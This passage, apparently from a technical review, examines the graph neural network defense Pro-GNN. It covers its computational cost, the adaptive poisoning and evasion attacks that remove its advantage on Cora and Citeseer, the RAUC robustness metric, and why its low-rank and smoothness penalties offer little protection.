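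- **A fixed number of similar nodes.** With 50 candidates per node, Pubmed has just under a million weights. The fast version of GRCN, another graph-learning method, compares all pairs once in the first epoch and afterwards updates only each node's best candidates. A useful edge that is missing from that first selection can't return later.
- **Anchor nodes.** The scalable version of a method called IDGL compares each node with a random sample of anchors instead of with every other node. With 500 anchors, Pubmed has about ten million weights. The method no longer learns a separate weight for two ordinary nodes.

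Zhou and colleagues warn that restricting the weights to existing edges or anchors commonly limits what a method can learn. They suggest sampling, which already speeds up ordinary GNNs, as a more promising approach. Pro-GNN's low-rank step also spreads weight beyond any fixed set of candidates. To stay within such a set, the defense would have to discard that weight after every pass, including the part that restores deleted edges.

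### Filtering edges without training

KCES, the method in the 2026 timing test, scores edges instead of learning weights for them. Jia and colleagues pool the features once and cluster the nodes, using the clusters in place of labels. From these they compute a measure of the graph's complexity, which appears in a bound on the GNN's test error. Each edge's score is the change in this measure when the edge is removed. KCES then deletes the highest-scoring edges and trains a GCN once on the remaining graph.

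A naive version would also be slow, because every edge requires a new similarity matrix and its inverse. The implementation uses only a small neighborhood around each edge and updates the previous inverse instead of recomputing it. It can also score many edges in parallel, since the scores don't depend on each other. These changes bring the total time on Pubmed to 6.4 seconds, about 1,150 times faster than Pro-GNN.

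KCES is fast, but it cannot restore deleted edges, and it deletes edges outright instead of weakening them. The score measures only the size of the change, so a high-scoring edge may be helpful, especially in a clean graph. The defender must also decide what share of the edges to delete. Jia and colleagues searched from 10% to 90% using validation labels. This search is fast because the scores stay the same and each attempt needs only about two more seconds of GCN training on Pubmed.

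The KCES team also tested it on ogbn-arxiv, using PRBCD, a gradient-based attack built for large graphs, because Metattack was too computationally demanding at this size. After the attack changed 10% of the edges, KCES scored 58.6%, compared with the 55.2% that Li and colleagues measured for a classifier without the graph. The test shows that edge filtering can scale, but not how KCES would do against an attacker who chooses edges with low scores.

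### How the cost limits the evidence

Pubmed was the largest graph in the original tests by Jin and colleagues, who used a weaker attack on it to limit the computation. Larger graphs are difficult for both the attack and the defense because Metattack, like Pro-GNN, computes a value for every pair of nodes. Other graph-learning methods have similar trouble. Li and colleagues tried ten on the original ogbn-arxiv graph, and eight ran out of memory. Of the other two, only SUBLIME was more accurate than a GCN, by one point.

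Careful testing takes a long time even on Pubmed. The original design had ten runs at each of six perturbation rates, which at two hours per run takes about five days for one graph, one attack and one choice of penalty weights. Using five data splits instead of one would take about 25 days. Trying three values for each of the four weights in the objective means 81 combinations, which would take about a week with a single run each. This may be one reason why the settings search by Zhou and colleagues left out the penalty weights.

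Adaptive attacks take the most computation because the attacker has to train the defense many times. A 10% attack on Pubmed changes about 4,400 edges. If an attacker followed Metattack's procedure against Pro-GNN and retrained from scratch after each change, the training alone would take more than a year at two hours per training run. Changing many edges at once saves time, but differentiating through training still requires a lot of memory. Keeping one dense matrix for each of 100 training steps takes 2.5 GB on Cora and 156 GB on Pubmed. Saving fewer steps and recomputing the rest reduces the memory but adds time.

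Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Pro-GNN directly, but they had to leave out the nuclear norm when training the extra models that guided one of their attacks, because the penalty added so much computation. Even with this simplification, they estimate that reproducing the Pro-GNN experiments takes several days on a GPU, compared with a few hours for most of the other defenses. They used five data splits but only two graphs, both small citation networks, and explain that larger datasets were "barely possible" because most defenses scale poorly.

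## Attacks optimized against Pro-GNN itself

Jin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that Pro-GNN "improves the overall robustness under various adversarial attacks", but they tested no attacks designed with the defense in mind. When Mujkanovic and colleagues optimized attacks against Pro-GNN itself, it did no better on Cora than an undefended GCN. A later study, co-written by one of Pro-GNN's creators, found that Pro-GNN offered little or no gain over a GCN when the attack came after training.

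### Defenses, settings and budgets

The idea of designing an attack for each defense comes from computer vision. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defenses they studied. Those seven had seemed strong because they made gradients useless to an attacker, which blocks gradient-based attacks but doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that research on graph defenses had ignored the need to test each defense against attacks designed for it.

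"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" attacks seven of the 49 published defenses it categorizes, usually the most cited one in its category. The seven were chosen before any experiments were run, so the selection could not favor defenses that happened to fail. Pro-GNN represents methods that repair the graph with help from the training labels. The others are GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, RGCN, GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. GRAND trains on many randomly altered copies of the features and penalizes inconsistent predictions. Soft-Median-GDC pools neighbors with an approximate median so that one extreme neighbor has less influence.

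Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their tests on Citeseer and the graph that Jin and colleagues call Cora, with five random splits of each. As in the 2020 Pro-GNN tests, each split used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The attacks included both poisoning and evasion, and each kind targeted either the whole test set or single nodes. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of the edges.

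The single-node test used 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six groups that ranged from nodes with one neighbor to nodes with 15 to 25. The attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. This was much harder than the 2020 Nettack test, which allowed at most five changes per target.

Many of the defenses were not very robust with their published settings. To avoid dismissing a good defense because of poor settings, Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that made each one more robust to the adaptive attacks without changing its accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the GCN in the same way, whereas in 2020 only the defenses had tuned settings.

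For each model and budget, they tried several attacks and kept the most damaging result. They included attacks with smaller budgets, since an attacker doesn't have to make every permitted change. A model's accuracy curve therefore can never rise as the budget grows. They also tested each model on the graphs they had made to defeat the other models, which usually lowered the curve only slightly.

For comparison, they also transferred non-adaptive attacks from a GCN with common settings. In the whole-graph tests, they ran several attacks on that GCN and transferred the strongest at each budget. They expect this to be slightly stronger than the non-adaptive attacks in most other papers, so the gap between their adaptive and non-adaptive results, if anything, understates the gap between their adaptive results and the results in those papers.

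### A single score for all budgets

A defense can look good at one budget and poor at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarize each curve with a score called RAUC, for relative area under the curve. Let c(b) be the model's accuracy at budget b under the strongest attack found, and let a be the accuracy of the no-graph baseline. The score is

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\frac1Z\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db,$$

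where b₀ is the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to a. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to discard the graph, so larger budgets don't count. The constant Z scales the score so that 0 corresponds to the no-graph baseline and 1 to perfect accuracy.

The natural choice for Z is a perfect classifier's area over the tested budgets, which is (1 − a) × 15% here. Suppose the no-graph baseline is 65% and a GNN's accuracy falls linearly from 85% on the clean graph to 65% at a budget of 6%. The area between the curve and the baseline is ½ × 20 × 6 = 60, and a perfect classifier's area is 35 × 15 = 525, so the RAUC is about 0.11.

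These models cannot score 1, because they make mistakes even on the clean graph. A GNN that kept 85% accuracy at every budget would score 20/35 ≈ 0.57. Consistent with this, the attack designed for GCN-SVD barely affects the other models and leaves them with published scores of 0.48 to 0.55.

RAUC rewards accuracy on the clean graph as well as resistance to attack, so a defense that is equally mediocre on every graph does not score well. A small difference in RAUC can therefore come from a small difference in clean accuracy rather than from better resistance to attack.

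Mujkanovic and colleagues use the ordinary area under the curve for single nodes. They don't need a cutoff there because their attacks get almost every target misclassified within the maximum budget.

### Searching many edge changes at once

Metattack changes one edge at a time and doesn't revisit earlier changes. Most of the stronger attacks in this study instead use projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts all the possible changes together and can revise any of them until the end.

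PGD gives each pair of nodes a number pᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, the probability of changing that pair. During the search, the attacked model receives a graph with fractional edges:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,p_{ij}.$$

A pair with no edge in A, the graph before the attack, gets weight pᵢⱼ, and an existing edge's weight drops to 1 − pᵢⱼ. Each step moves the probabilities in the direction that increases the attacker's objective. If their sum, which is the expected number of changes, exceeds the budget Δ, the attack lowers them until the sum fits. At the end, the attack draws several unweighted graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one within the budget. Some of the damage may disappear in this last step, since an unweighted graph can affect the model differently from one with fractional edges.

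In an evasion attack, the gradient passes only through the trained classifier. For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues also combined PGD with Metattack's meta-gradient, which passes back through the training steps. They found that this combination, which they call Meta-PGD, was often stronger than Metattack. Together, Metattack and Meta-PGD produced most of the strongest poisoning attacks on the whole test set. For single nodes, the best attack was usually a simple greedy search that tries every possible edge change and makes the one that helps the attack most, without using gradients.

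The attacker's objective also matters. Many attacks maximize cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which can waste changes on nodes that the model already misclassifies. With two classes, lowering the probability of a node's true class from 1% to 0.1% raises the loss by 2.3 but gains the attacker nothing, because the node was already misclassified. Lowering that probability from 55% to 45% for another node flips the prediction but raises the loss by only 0.2.

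One of the replacements they used applies tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, to the margin between the pre-softmax scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. With this objective, the useless change counts for about 0.0002 and the useful one for about 0.4, so the search concentrates on nodes it can still flip.

These improvements strengthen the attack even when there is no defense. Judging from the published plot, the best poisoning attacks brought the tuned GCN down to the no-graph baseline on Cora with a budget of roughly 8% or less. Metattack needed 15% to 20% in the 2020 tests.

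### Adapting the search to Pro-GNN

The first attempt to poison Pro-GNN seemed to show that it was robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues trained a Pro-GNN model on the clean graph, used PGD to attack it by altering edges, and then trained a new Pro-GNN model on the altered graph. The attack worked only if the new model used the same random seed, and so started from the same weights as the first.

This protection came from how they had computed the attack. Pro-GNN can learn a different graph and classifier from each random start, and the search had found edges that exploited one particular result. They therefore trained several auxiliary Pro-GNN models on the clean graph with different seeds and picked one at random for each PGD step. Over many steps, an edge that harms only one of these models gains little probability, while an edge that harms most of them keeps gaining it. If they had stopped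 after the first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated Pro-GNN's robustness.

To save time, the attack leaves the nuclear norm out of the auxiliary models, which reportedly does not weaken it. Meta-PGD also leaves the term out when differentiating through training, because it is not differentiable. Even where a derivative exists, differentiating through a singular value decomposition can be numerically unstable, because the formula for the derivatives of the singular vectors divides by differences between singular values, and the result becomes very large when two values are nearly equal.

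PGD also sometimes failed to find a damaging graph, so the researchers restarted it from different random points. Meta-PGD made little progress from the unmodified graph, so they started it from a strong set of changes it had already found against a GCN. They describe the work as "engineering and tinkering" and report that the attack needed all of these adjustments to succeed.

The attacker therefore optimizes against an approximation of Pro-GNN. For the final poisoning test, Mujkanovic and colleagues restored the nuclear norm and trained the complete defense on the altered graph, so the reported accuracy is that of the real Pro-GNN. The shortcuts can make the search miss more damaging graphs, but they cannot make Pro-GNN look worse on the tested graph than it is.

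In the 2020 tests, the nuclear norm was the most useful single penalty, yet an attack that ignored it still removed Pro-GNN's advantage. An attack that properly accounted for the norm might do better.

### Results for all seven defenses

Robustness scores were on average 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under the non-adaptive ones, so a defense that scored 0.50 in the usual test would typically score about 0.30. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. It was similar on Cora and Citeseer, but the best defenses differed between the two graphs. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer.

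Almost half of the defenses did worse than the tuned GCN when the attack targeted the whole test set, and most of the others were about as robust as it was. In the published plots, accuracies mostly differ by no more than about four percentage points. GCN-SVD was far worse than the rest. On Cora, a poisoning attack that changed 2.5% of the edges reduced its accuracy to 24%, and an evasion attack that changed 5% reduced it to 9%. In the 2020 tests, GCN-SVD still had 52% accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges.

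GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage over the GCN, but less than their creators had reported. Pro-GNN was neither notably strong nor notably weak.

### Pro-GNN's scores on Cora

The next table shows RAUC for whole-graph attacks on Cora. The paper prints these values in a heat map, rounded to two decimals.

| Model under attack | Attack computed against | RAUC, poisoning | RAUC, evasion |
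|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | GCN | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GCN | Pro-GNN | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Pro-GNN | GCN | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Pro-GNN | Pro-GNN | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Under the attack computed against the GCN, Pro-GNN seems somewhat more robust than the GCN, with scores of 0.14 and 0.27 compared with 0.12 and 0.21. The attacks computed against Pro-GNN lower its scores to 0.10 and 0.21. These match the GCN's lowest scores in the table, so Pro-GNN loses its advantage for both poisoning and evasion.

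Under poisoning, the GCN scores lowest on the graphs made to attack Pro-GNN, not on those made to attack the GCN itself. Comparing the two models only under their own attacks is therefore misleading, because it makes Pro-GNN appear slightly worse than the GCN (0.10 against 0.12) when the GCN has not faced the strongest available attack. The poisoning attack made for Pro-GNN was also the strongest transferred attack, or tied for the strongest, on each of the other six defenses. One likely reason is that it started from an attack on a GCN and then had to work against several models with different seeds.

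A score of 0.10 is also low in absolute terms. If the no-graph baseline is 65%, this score means Pro-GNN beats the baseline by an average of only 3.5 points over budgets from 0 to 15%, counting the margin as zero beyond b₀. Applying the same formula to the accuracies Jin and colleagues reported under Metattack, with linear interpolation between their perturbation rates, gives about 0.48 for Pro-GNN and 0.31 for the GCN. Both models look far more robust in the older test, and Pro-GNN's lead of 0.17 is much larger than any lead in the table.

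The attacker's knowledge of the defense explains only part of that change. Even under the poisoning attack made for the GCN, Pro-GNN's lead was only 0.02, which amounts to less than one percentage point on average over the tested budgets. The GCN's better settings and the stronger search probably explain much of the rest, but the study does not separate their effects. The small lead is consistent with the GSLB benchmark, where Pro-GNN barely outperformed the GCN on Cora under a transferred Metattack.

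### Single nodes and a later test

In the single-node tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that most defenses gained little or nothing over the GCN. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports Pro-GNN's accuracy in a similar test. The paper proposes a competing defense, RUNG, but one of its authors, Xiaorui Liu, also worked on Pro-GNN. Hou, Feng and colleagues used the earlier study's splits and adaptive PGD attack, and also averaged over five splits. The attacks are evasion attacks, and the table gives their budgets as shares of the target's number of neighbors.

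| Graph | Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Cora | Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Cora | No-graph baseline | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 79.3 | 44.7 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Citeseer | Pro-GNN | 80.0 | 42.7 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Citeseer | No-graph baseline | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

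On Cora, Pro-GNN has a small lead over the GCN at the lower budgets. The largest gap is 9 points, at the 50% budget, where the standard deviations are 6 points for the GCN and 8 for Pro-GNN. On Citeseer, the two models are about equal. Both fall far below the no-graph baseline once the attacker can change 20% of a target's edges. When the attacker can make as many changes as the target has neighbors, Pro-GNN classifies at most one target in ten correctly.

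RUNG still classified 70.7% of the Cora targets correctly at that budget, so the attack is less effective against some GNNs. But even RUNG was slightly less accurate than the no-graph baseline.

Hou and colleagues also tested evasion attacks on the whole test set, using adaptive attacks and attacks transferred from a GCN. The no-graph baseline was 65.0% on Cora and 67.7% on Citeseer.

| Graph and attack | Model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
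|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, transferred | GCN | 85.0 | 76.0 | 70.6 | 62.1 | 49.8 |
| Cora, transferred | Pro-GNN | 85.6 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 53.2 |
| Cora, adaptive | GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| Cora, adaptive | Pro-GNN | 85.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Citeseer, transferred | GCN | 74.8 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 54.5 | 43.4 |
| Citeseer, transferred | Pro-GNN | 74.2 | 66.8 | 62.3 | 55.0 | 43.7 |
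| Citeseer, adaptive | GCN | 74.8 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
| Citeseer, adaptive | Pro-GNN | 74.2 | 65.6 | 60.3 | 52.7 | 40.8 |

Under the adaptive attack, Pro-GNN beats the GCN by one to three points on Cora but is slightly worse on Citeseer, where a defender would already do better without the graph at a 5% budget. The RAUC formula gives roughly 0.24 for the GCN and 0.27 for Pro-GNN on Cora, compared with 0.21 for both in the earlier study by Mujkanovic and colleagues. That study kept the best of several attacks at each budget, so its lower scores make sense.

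Pro-GNN gains surprisingly little even under the transferred attack, so an adaptive attack has little advantage to remove. On Cora, the adaptive attack lowers its accuracy by only one or two points more than the transferred one does. GNNGuard, which has a large advantage under the transferred attack, drops from 69.9% to 51.0% on Cora at the 40% budget when the attack takes the defense into account.

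A likely explanation is that in an evasion attack, the attacker adds false edges after Pro-GNN has finished repairing the graph, so these tests mostly measure how well a classifier trained on a cleaned version of the original graph performs when new edges are added. They are weaker evidence about Pro-GNN's intended use than poisoning tests are, and Hou and colleagues did not include Pro-GNN in theirs. The conclusion that an adaptive attack removes Pro-GNN's advantage under poisoning therefore depends mainly on the 2022 study.

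### Knowledge of the defense

The attacker in these tests knows the model, its parameters, the data and every defensive measure, which few real attackers would. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that it makes transferred attacks relevant to security. They use the stronger assumption to measure the worst case. A defense that withstands an attacker who knows everything is less likely to have weaknesses that a less informed attacker could find. They also hope that such tests will spare practitioners an arms race in which each new defense is broken once someone studies it.

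A first successful attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop, and one on GCN-SVD took about three days. Attacking Pro-GNN required many more adjustments than attacking GCN-Jaccard, as well as days of GPU time, which might deter a casual attacker. But once someone publishes the methods, later attackers can reuse them with less work.

The scores under the attack made for the GCN are more relevant to a defender who considers full knowledge unrealistic. That attacker knows nothing about Pro-GNN, but Pro-GNN's advantage in RAUC on Cora is still small, at 0.02 for poisoning and 0.06 for evasion. The advantage might be larger against a weaker attacker who uses a standard library, as it was in the 2020 tests.

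### Comparing two upper bounds

Every score in the study is only an upper bound on robustness, so comparing two of them requires some care. Let r be a model's true robustness and u its measured score. For Pro-GNN and the GCN,

$$r_{\text{Pro}}\le u_{\text{Pro}},\qquad r_{\text{GCN}}\le u_{\text{GCN}}.$$

Equal measured scores do not prove that the true worst-case scores are equal. The GCN's bound is probably tighter, because a GCN is quick to train and easy to differentiate, so the search can follow its actual gradients. The search against Pro-GNN relied on approximations and is more likely to have missed the most damaging graphs.

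One might object that this makes the comparison unfair, but if anything it favors Pro-GNN. If the GCN's score is close to its true robustness, then

$$r_{\text{Pro}}\le u_{\text{Pro}}= u_{\text{GCN}}\approx r_{\text{GCN}},$$

so Pro-GNN is no more robust than the GCN, and could be less so. For Pro-GNN to be truly more robust, the GCN's bound would have to be the looser one. That is possible, and the poisoning attack made for Pro-GNN shows that there was some room to improve on the GCN's own attack. But the improvement was only from 0.12 to 0.10, and the search had no obvious difficulty with the GCN.

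Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies with those who propose a defense, and that they should make a reasonable effort to break it themselves. By that standard, Pro-GNN has no demonstrated worst-case advantage over a GCN on Cora. The study supports this claim well, but the claim does not imply that Pro-GNN's penalties never help.

### Only two graphs

The choice of graphs is a more serious limitation. Cora and Citeseer are small, sparse citation graphs, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a defense's success depends on the dataset. They leave open whether robustness would be even worse on other graphs. They also ran an adaptive attack on ogbn-arxiv, but that graph is too large for Pro-GNN.

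Polblogs would have been a more useful addition because Pro-GNN had its clearest lead in GSLB on that graph. It is smaller than Cora, so size is not an obstacle. Neither Mujkanovic and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues attacked Pro-GNN on Polblogs.

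## Why the three assumptions give little protection

Pro-GNN's assumptions describe how clean graphs differed from graphs poisoned by Metattack, whose objective did not penalize raising the rank or linking dissimilar papers. Other damaging changes produce few of these differences, so the penalties do little to oppose them. But the attacks that removed Pro-GNN's advantage on Cora still mostly added edges, and the papers they linked were at least as dissimilar as those linked by attacks on an undefended GCN. The penalties therefore also seem too weak to undo many of the changes they do oppose.

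An attacker who knows about the penalties can subtract them from the attack's objective, as Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest. Against Pro-GNN, the attacker would solve

$$\max_{A}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(X,S^*)\big)-c\,\big(\alpha\|A\|_1+\beta\|A\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L_A X)\big),$$

within the usual budget. Here S* and θ* are what Pro-GNN learns from A, L̂_A is the normalized Laplacian of A, and c determines how much damage the attacker gives up to keep the penalties low.

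### Harmful changes with low penalties

The earlier example with two triangles shows that such graphs exist. It is an illustration, not a recorded attack. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form the other, and every node has a self-loop.

| Graph | Edge changes | Rank | Nuclear norm | ℓ₁ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Edge 3–4 added | 1 | 4 | 7.46 | 20 |
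| Edge 1–3 deleted | 1 | 4 | 6.83 | 16 |
| Node 3 cut off (1–3 and 2–3 deleted) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Node 3 moved to the other triangle | 5 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

Cutting off node 3 leaves fully linked groups of two, one and three nodes. Their singular values are 2, 1 and 3, so the nuclear norm is still 6, while the ℓ₁ norm falls from 18 to 14. Neither penalty is lower for the clean graph than for this one.

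Neither thresholding step can restore the lost edges. The ℓ₁ step only moves entries toward zero. The nuclear norm step reduces singular values, each of which belongs to a pattern within one group, so it changes weights inside the groups and leaves the entries between them at zero. It can restore a single deleted edge of a triangle, as in the earlier example, but only because a path still connects the two nodes.

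In larger graphs too, deleting all the edges between two groups of nodes never raises the nuclear norm, by a standard result on matrix norms. Pro-GNN starts from a matrix without self-loops, where cutting off node 3 lowers the norm from 8 to 6.

The other terms don't help much either. The distance term keeps the missing edges at zero because the graph the defender received doesn't contain them. The feature smoothness term also penalizes restoring them. Even if all the papers have the same 20 words, each unit of weight restored between nodes 3 and 1 initially adds about 1.7 to that term, because the two nodes now have different total edge weights.

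Only the classification loss could bring the edges back. Its gradient covers every pair of nodes, including pairs without an edge. If node 3 has a label and the model misclassifies it, the gradient can add weight between node 3 and nodes that would help classify it. But the gradient must outweigh the ℓ₁ and smoothness penalties, or the thresholding removes the new weight.

But the attacker wants errors on unlabeled nodes. If node 3 is unlabeled, the missing edges affect the loss only if node 1 or 2 has a label. With 10% of nodes labeled at random, this has a 19% chance of happening. In a real graph, a labeled node is more often within reach because the former neighbors have other neighbors. Even then, the gradient measures whether node 3's words help classify the labeled node, not whether the model classifies node 3 correctly.

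Cutting nodes off from their neighbors does limited harm, because the model can still classify them from their own words. It also takes many changes. On Cora, a 5% attack allows 253 changes, enough to isolate about 60 papers with an average number of neighbors, or 2.5% of the graph.

Moving node 3 to the other triangle does more damage, because node 3 then pools only from the wrong group. The rank and nuclear norm stay the same as in the clean graph. Any division of the six nodes into fully linked groups has a nuclear norm of 6, because a group of k nodes contributes a single singular value of k. Reducing each singular value by 0.75 leaves node 3's false edges with a weight of 0.81 and the true edge between nodes 1 and 2 with 0.63. Feature smoothness could expose the move only if node 3's words differ enough from those of its new neighbors.

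### Weak evidence about individual edges

Even when an attack leaves the expected traces, those traces may not reliably identify the false edges. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well different methods rank original edges above false ones after a 10% attack. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two of the methods are close to Pro-GNN's assumptions. One uses a singular value decomposition of the graph, and the other uses the similarity between the features of the two nodes an edge connects. The table shows the results for Metattack, which was not designed to evade either method.

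| Graph | Average neighbors | Singular values | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.7 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Cora | 3.9 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Cora-ML | 5.4 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Chameleon | 19.9 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Squirrel | 42.3 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages in which most links join pages of different classes. The low-rank assumption works very well on these dense graphs, but feature similarity is no better than guessing. On the sparse citation graphs, the low-rank assumption works poorly and feature similarity works much better. So a defender can't assume that both properties will be informative on a new graph.

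A score of 0.84 is also less useful than it sounds, because false edges are rare. A filter with that score could catch roughly three quarters of the false edges while wrongly flagging about a quarter of the true ones. On this version of Cora, which has 5,278 original edges, it would remove about 400 false edges and 1,300 true ones.

Pro-GNN weakens edges instead of removing them, so its mistakes do less harm, but its distance term also protects the attacker's edges. Suppose a false edge has weight s in the learned graph. Leaving out the nuclear norm and the classification loss, and treating the nodes' total weights as constant, the edge adds

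$$2(1-s)^2+2\alpha s+\lambda q s$$

to the objective, where q is the squared feature difference from the smoothness term. If the result lies between 0 and 1, the best weight is

$$s=1-\frac{\alpha}{2}-\frac{\lambda q}{4}.$$

If a false edge joins two papers with 20 words each, none in common, and a total edge weight of 4 each, q is 10. Mujkanovic and colleagues used α = λ = 0.1 in their tuned version of Pro-GNN for Cora, which gives this edge a weight of 0.70. A true edge between two papers of the same size and total edge weight that share half their words would get 0.83. These terms weaken the false edge more, but it keeps about 85% as much weight as the true one.

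The nuclear norm has to provide most of the remaining separation between real and false edges. The tuned version for Cora uses β = 10, which would reduce every singular value by 5 if the distance term were the only other term. A node whose k neighbors have no other links forms a star, whose nonzero singular values are √k. The star would survive this reduction only if the node had more than 25 neighbors. The average Cora paper has about four, so this penalty would erase most ordinary neighborhoods along with the false edges. The tuned model kept its accuracy on the clean graph, so either training stopped before S reached that point or the classification loss preserved enough useful edges.

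### What the strongest attacks changed

Mujkanovic and colleagues also plotted the graph's singular values before and after their strongest attacks on the GCN and on GCN-SVD, with a 7.5% budget. The attacks on GCN-SVD changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than the attacks on the GCN did.

Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed mainly the large singular values. This matters for Pro-GNN because its nuclear norm removes the small singular values first and only slightly reduces the large ones in relative terms. Jin and colleagues found that Metattack enlarges the singular values, but this does not show that damaging attacks must change mostly the small ones.

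The attack on GCN-SVD shows how an attacker can find edges that survive a low-rank filter. If v₁ to v_r are the patterns that the filter keeps, each node i and each possible edge between i and j get the scores

$$P_{ii}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}(v_k)_i^2,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}).$$

The filter will preserve most of the change when the score is near 1 and discard most of it when the score is near 0. In a star with 50 outer nodes, keeping the two patterns with nonzero singular values gives the center a score of 1 and each outer node a score of 0.02. Accordingly, the strongest attacks on GCN-SVD connected nodes that had very many neighbors.

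Pro-GNN's soft threshold should have a similar weakness. Subtracting 0.75 from each singular value removes 75% of a pattern with a singular value of 1 but only 7.5% of one with a value of 10. This is an inference from the formula, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did not plot the spectra of their attacks on Pro-GNN.

They compared all seven defenses by which pairs of nodes the attacks changed. The table summarizes their results relative to attacks on the GCN.

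| Defense | Changes made by the strongest attacks |
|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Pairs with at least some features in common; same class agreement |
| GCN-SVD | Pairs with many neighbors; more pairs from the same class |
| GNNGuard | Very similar features; more pairs from the same class; more deletions |
| Soft-Median-GDC | More similar features in single-node attacks; more pairs from the same class; more deletions |
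| GRAND | Features as dissimilar or more so; more deletions |
| RGCN and Pro-GNN | Features as dissimilar or more so |

Attacks on every model mostly added edges, so they did not defeat Pro-GNN mainly by cutting nodes off, even though its penalties do not discourage this.

The GCN-Jaccard result shows why feature similarity is a poor substitute for class agreement. In these tests, the defense deleted only edges between papers with no words in common. The attacks avoided such pairs but still connected papers from different classes as often as attacks on the GCN did. Evidently, enough papers on different topics shared a word to make this possible.

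Attacks on GNNGuard had to link similar papers, but attacks on Pro-GNN did not. If feature smoothness had been a serious obstacle, the attacks on Pro-GNN would probably have shifted toward similar papers too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because one of the main attacks on Pro-GNN started from changes that had worked against a GCN and may have kept their traits. Still, those changes were enough to remove Pro-GNN's advantage. On Cora, weak penalties explain Pro-GNN's failure better than careful evasion does.

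### Theory for similarity filters

There is some theory about defenses that rely on a graph property, though not about Pro-GNN itself. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who add new nodes to a graph after training and choose those nodes' features. Chen and colleagues prove that optimizing the features for damage makes a new node less and less similar to its target.

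Suppose an attacker starts from a set of false edges, replaces each with a new node that has the same effect, and then optimizes the new nodes' features. Chen and colleagues prove that if the defender uses a filter that deletes every edge whose similarity is no higher than the lowest in the clean graph, this attack does no more harm than the original false edges would have done. The proof uses a GNN without nonlinear steps and assumes that a node's features reveal its class exactly. Under that assumption, a classifier that ignored the graph would make no mistakes. The theorem therefore explains the filter's success only for a case in which the defender doesn't need the graph.

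The protection also depends on the attacker ignoring similarity. Chen and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective that rewards similarity between each new node and its neighbors. The modified attack broke the similarity-based defenses in experiments on 38 defense models and six benchmarks. This attack has an advantage because it can design new nodes with suitable features. An attacker of Pro-GNN, who can only change edges, has to find suitable pairs among the existing papers.

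Some attacks stay within the normal range of similarity without such a term. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested attacks that added real users from other graphs to networks of people sharing news stories. Even at a 25% budget, no attacked test graph had a lower similarity score than the training graphs. A filter set to the lowest clean score would therefore have caught none of them.

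Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the closest large-scale test for edge changes, using a version of GCN-Jaccard they built for the citation graph ogbn-arxiv. The filter gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack but did slightly worse than an ordinary GCN against an adaptive one. The test used a single random seed, so the loss of the filter's advantage matters more than the small difference.

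### Costlier or more noticeable attacks

Pro-GNN's penalties could be useful even if an attacker can get around them. If they rule out the most efficient changes, the attacker needs a larger budget to do the same damage. In the triangle example, adding one false edge raises the nuclear norm, while moving node 3 without raising the norm takes five changes. For a node with two neighbors, the single-node tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed only four changes.

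The tuning results give this argument some support. For Cora, Mujkanovic and colleagues raised α from 0.0005 to 0.1, λ from 0.001 to 0.1 and β from 1.5 to 10. For Citeseer, they used 0.2, 0.2 and 20. The heavier penalties made Pro-GNN more robust to adaptive attacks without lowering its accuracy on the clean graph. On both datasets, α and β were higher than any value Jin and colleagues tried in their sensitivity test, so the penalties can probably do more than the original settings showed.

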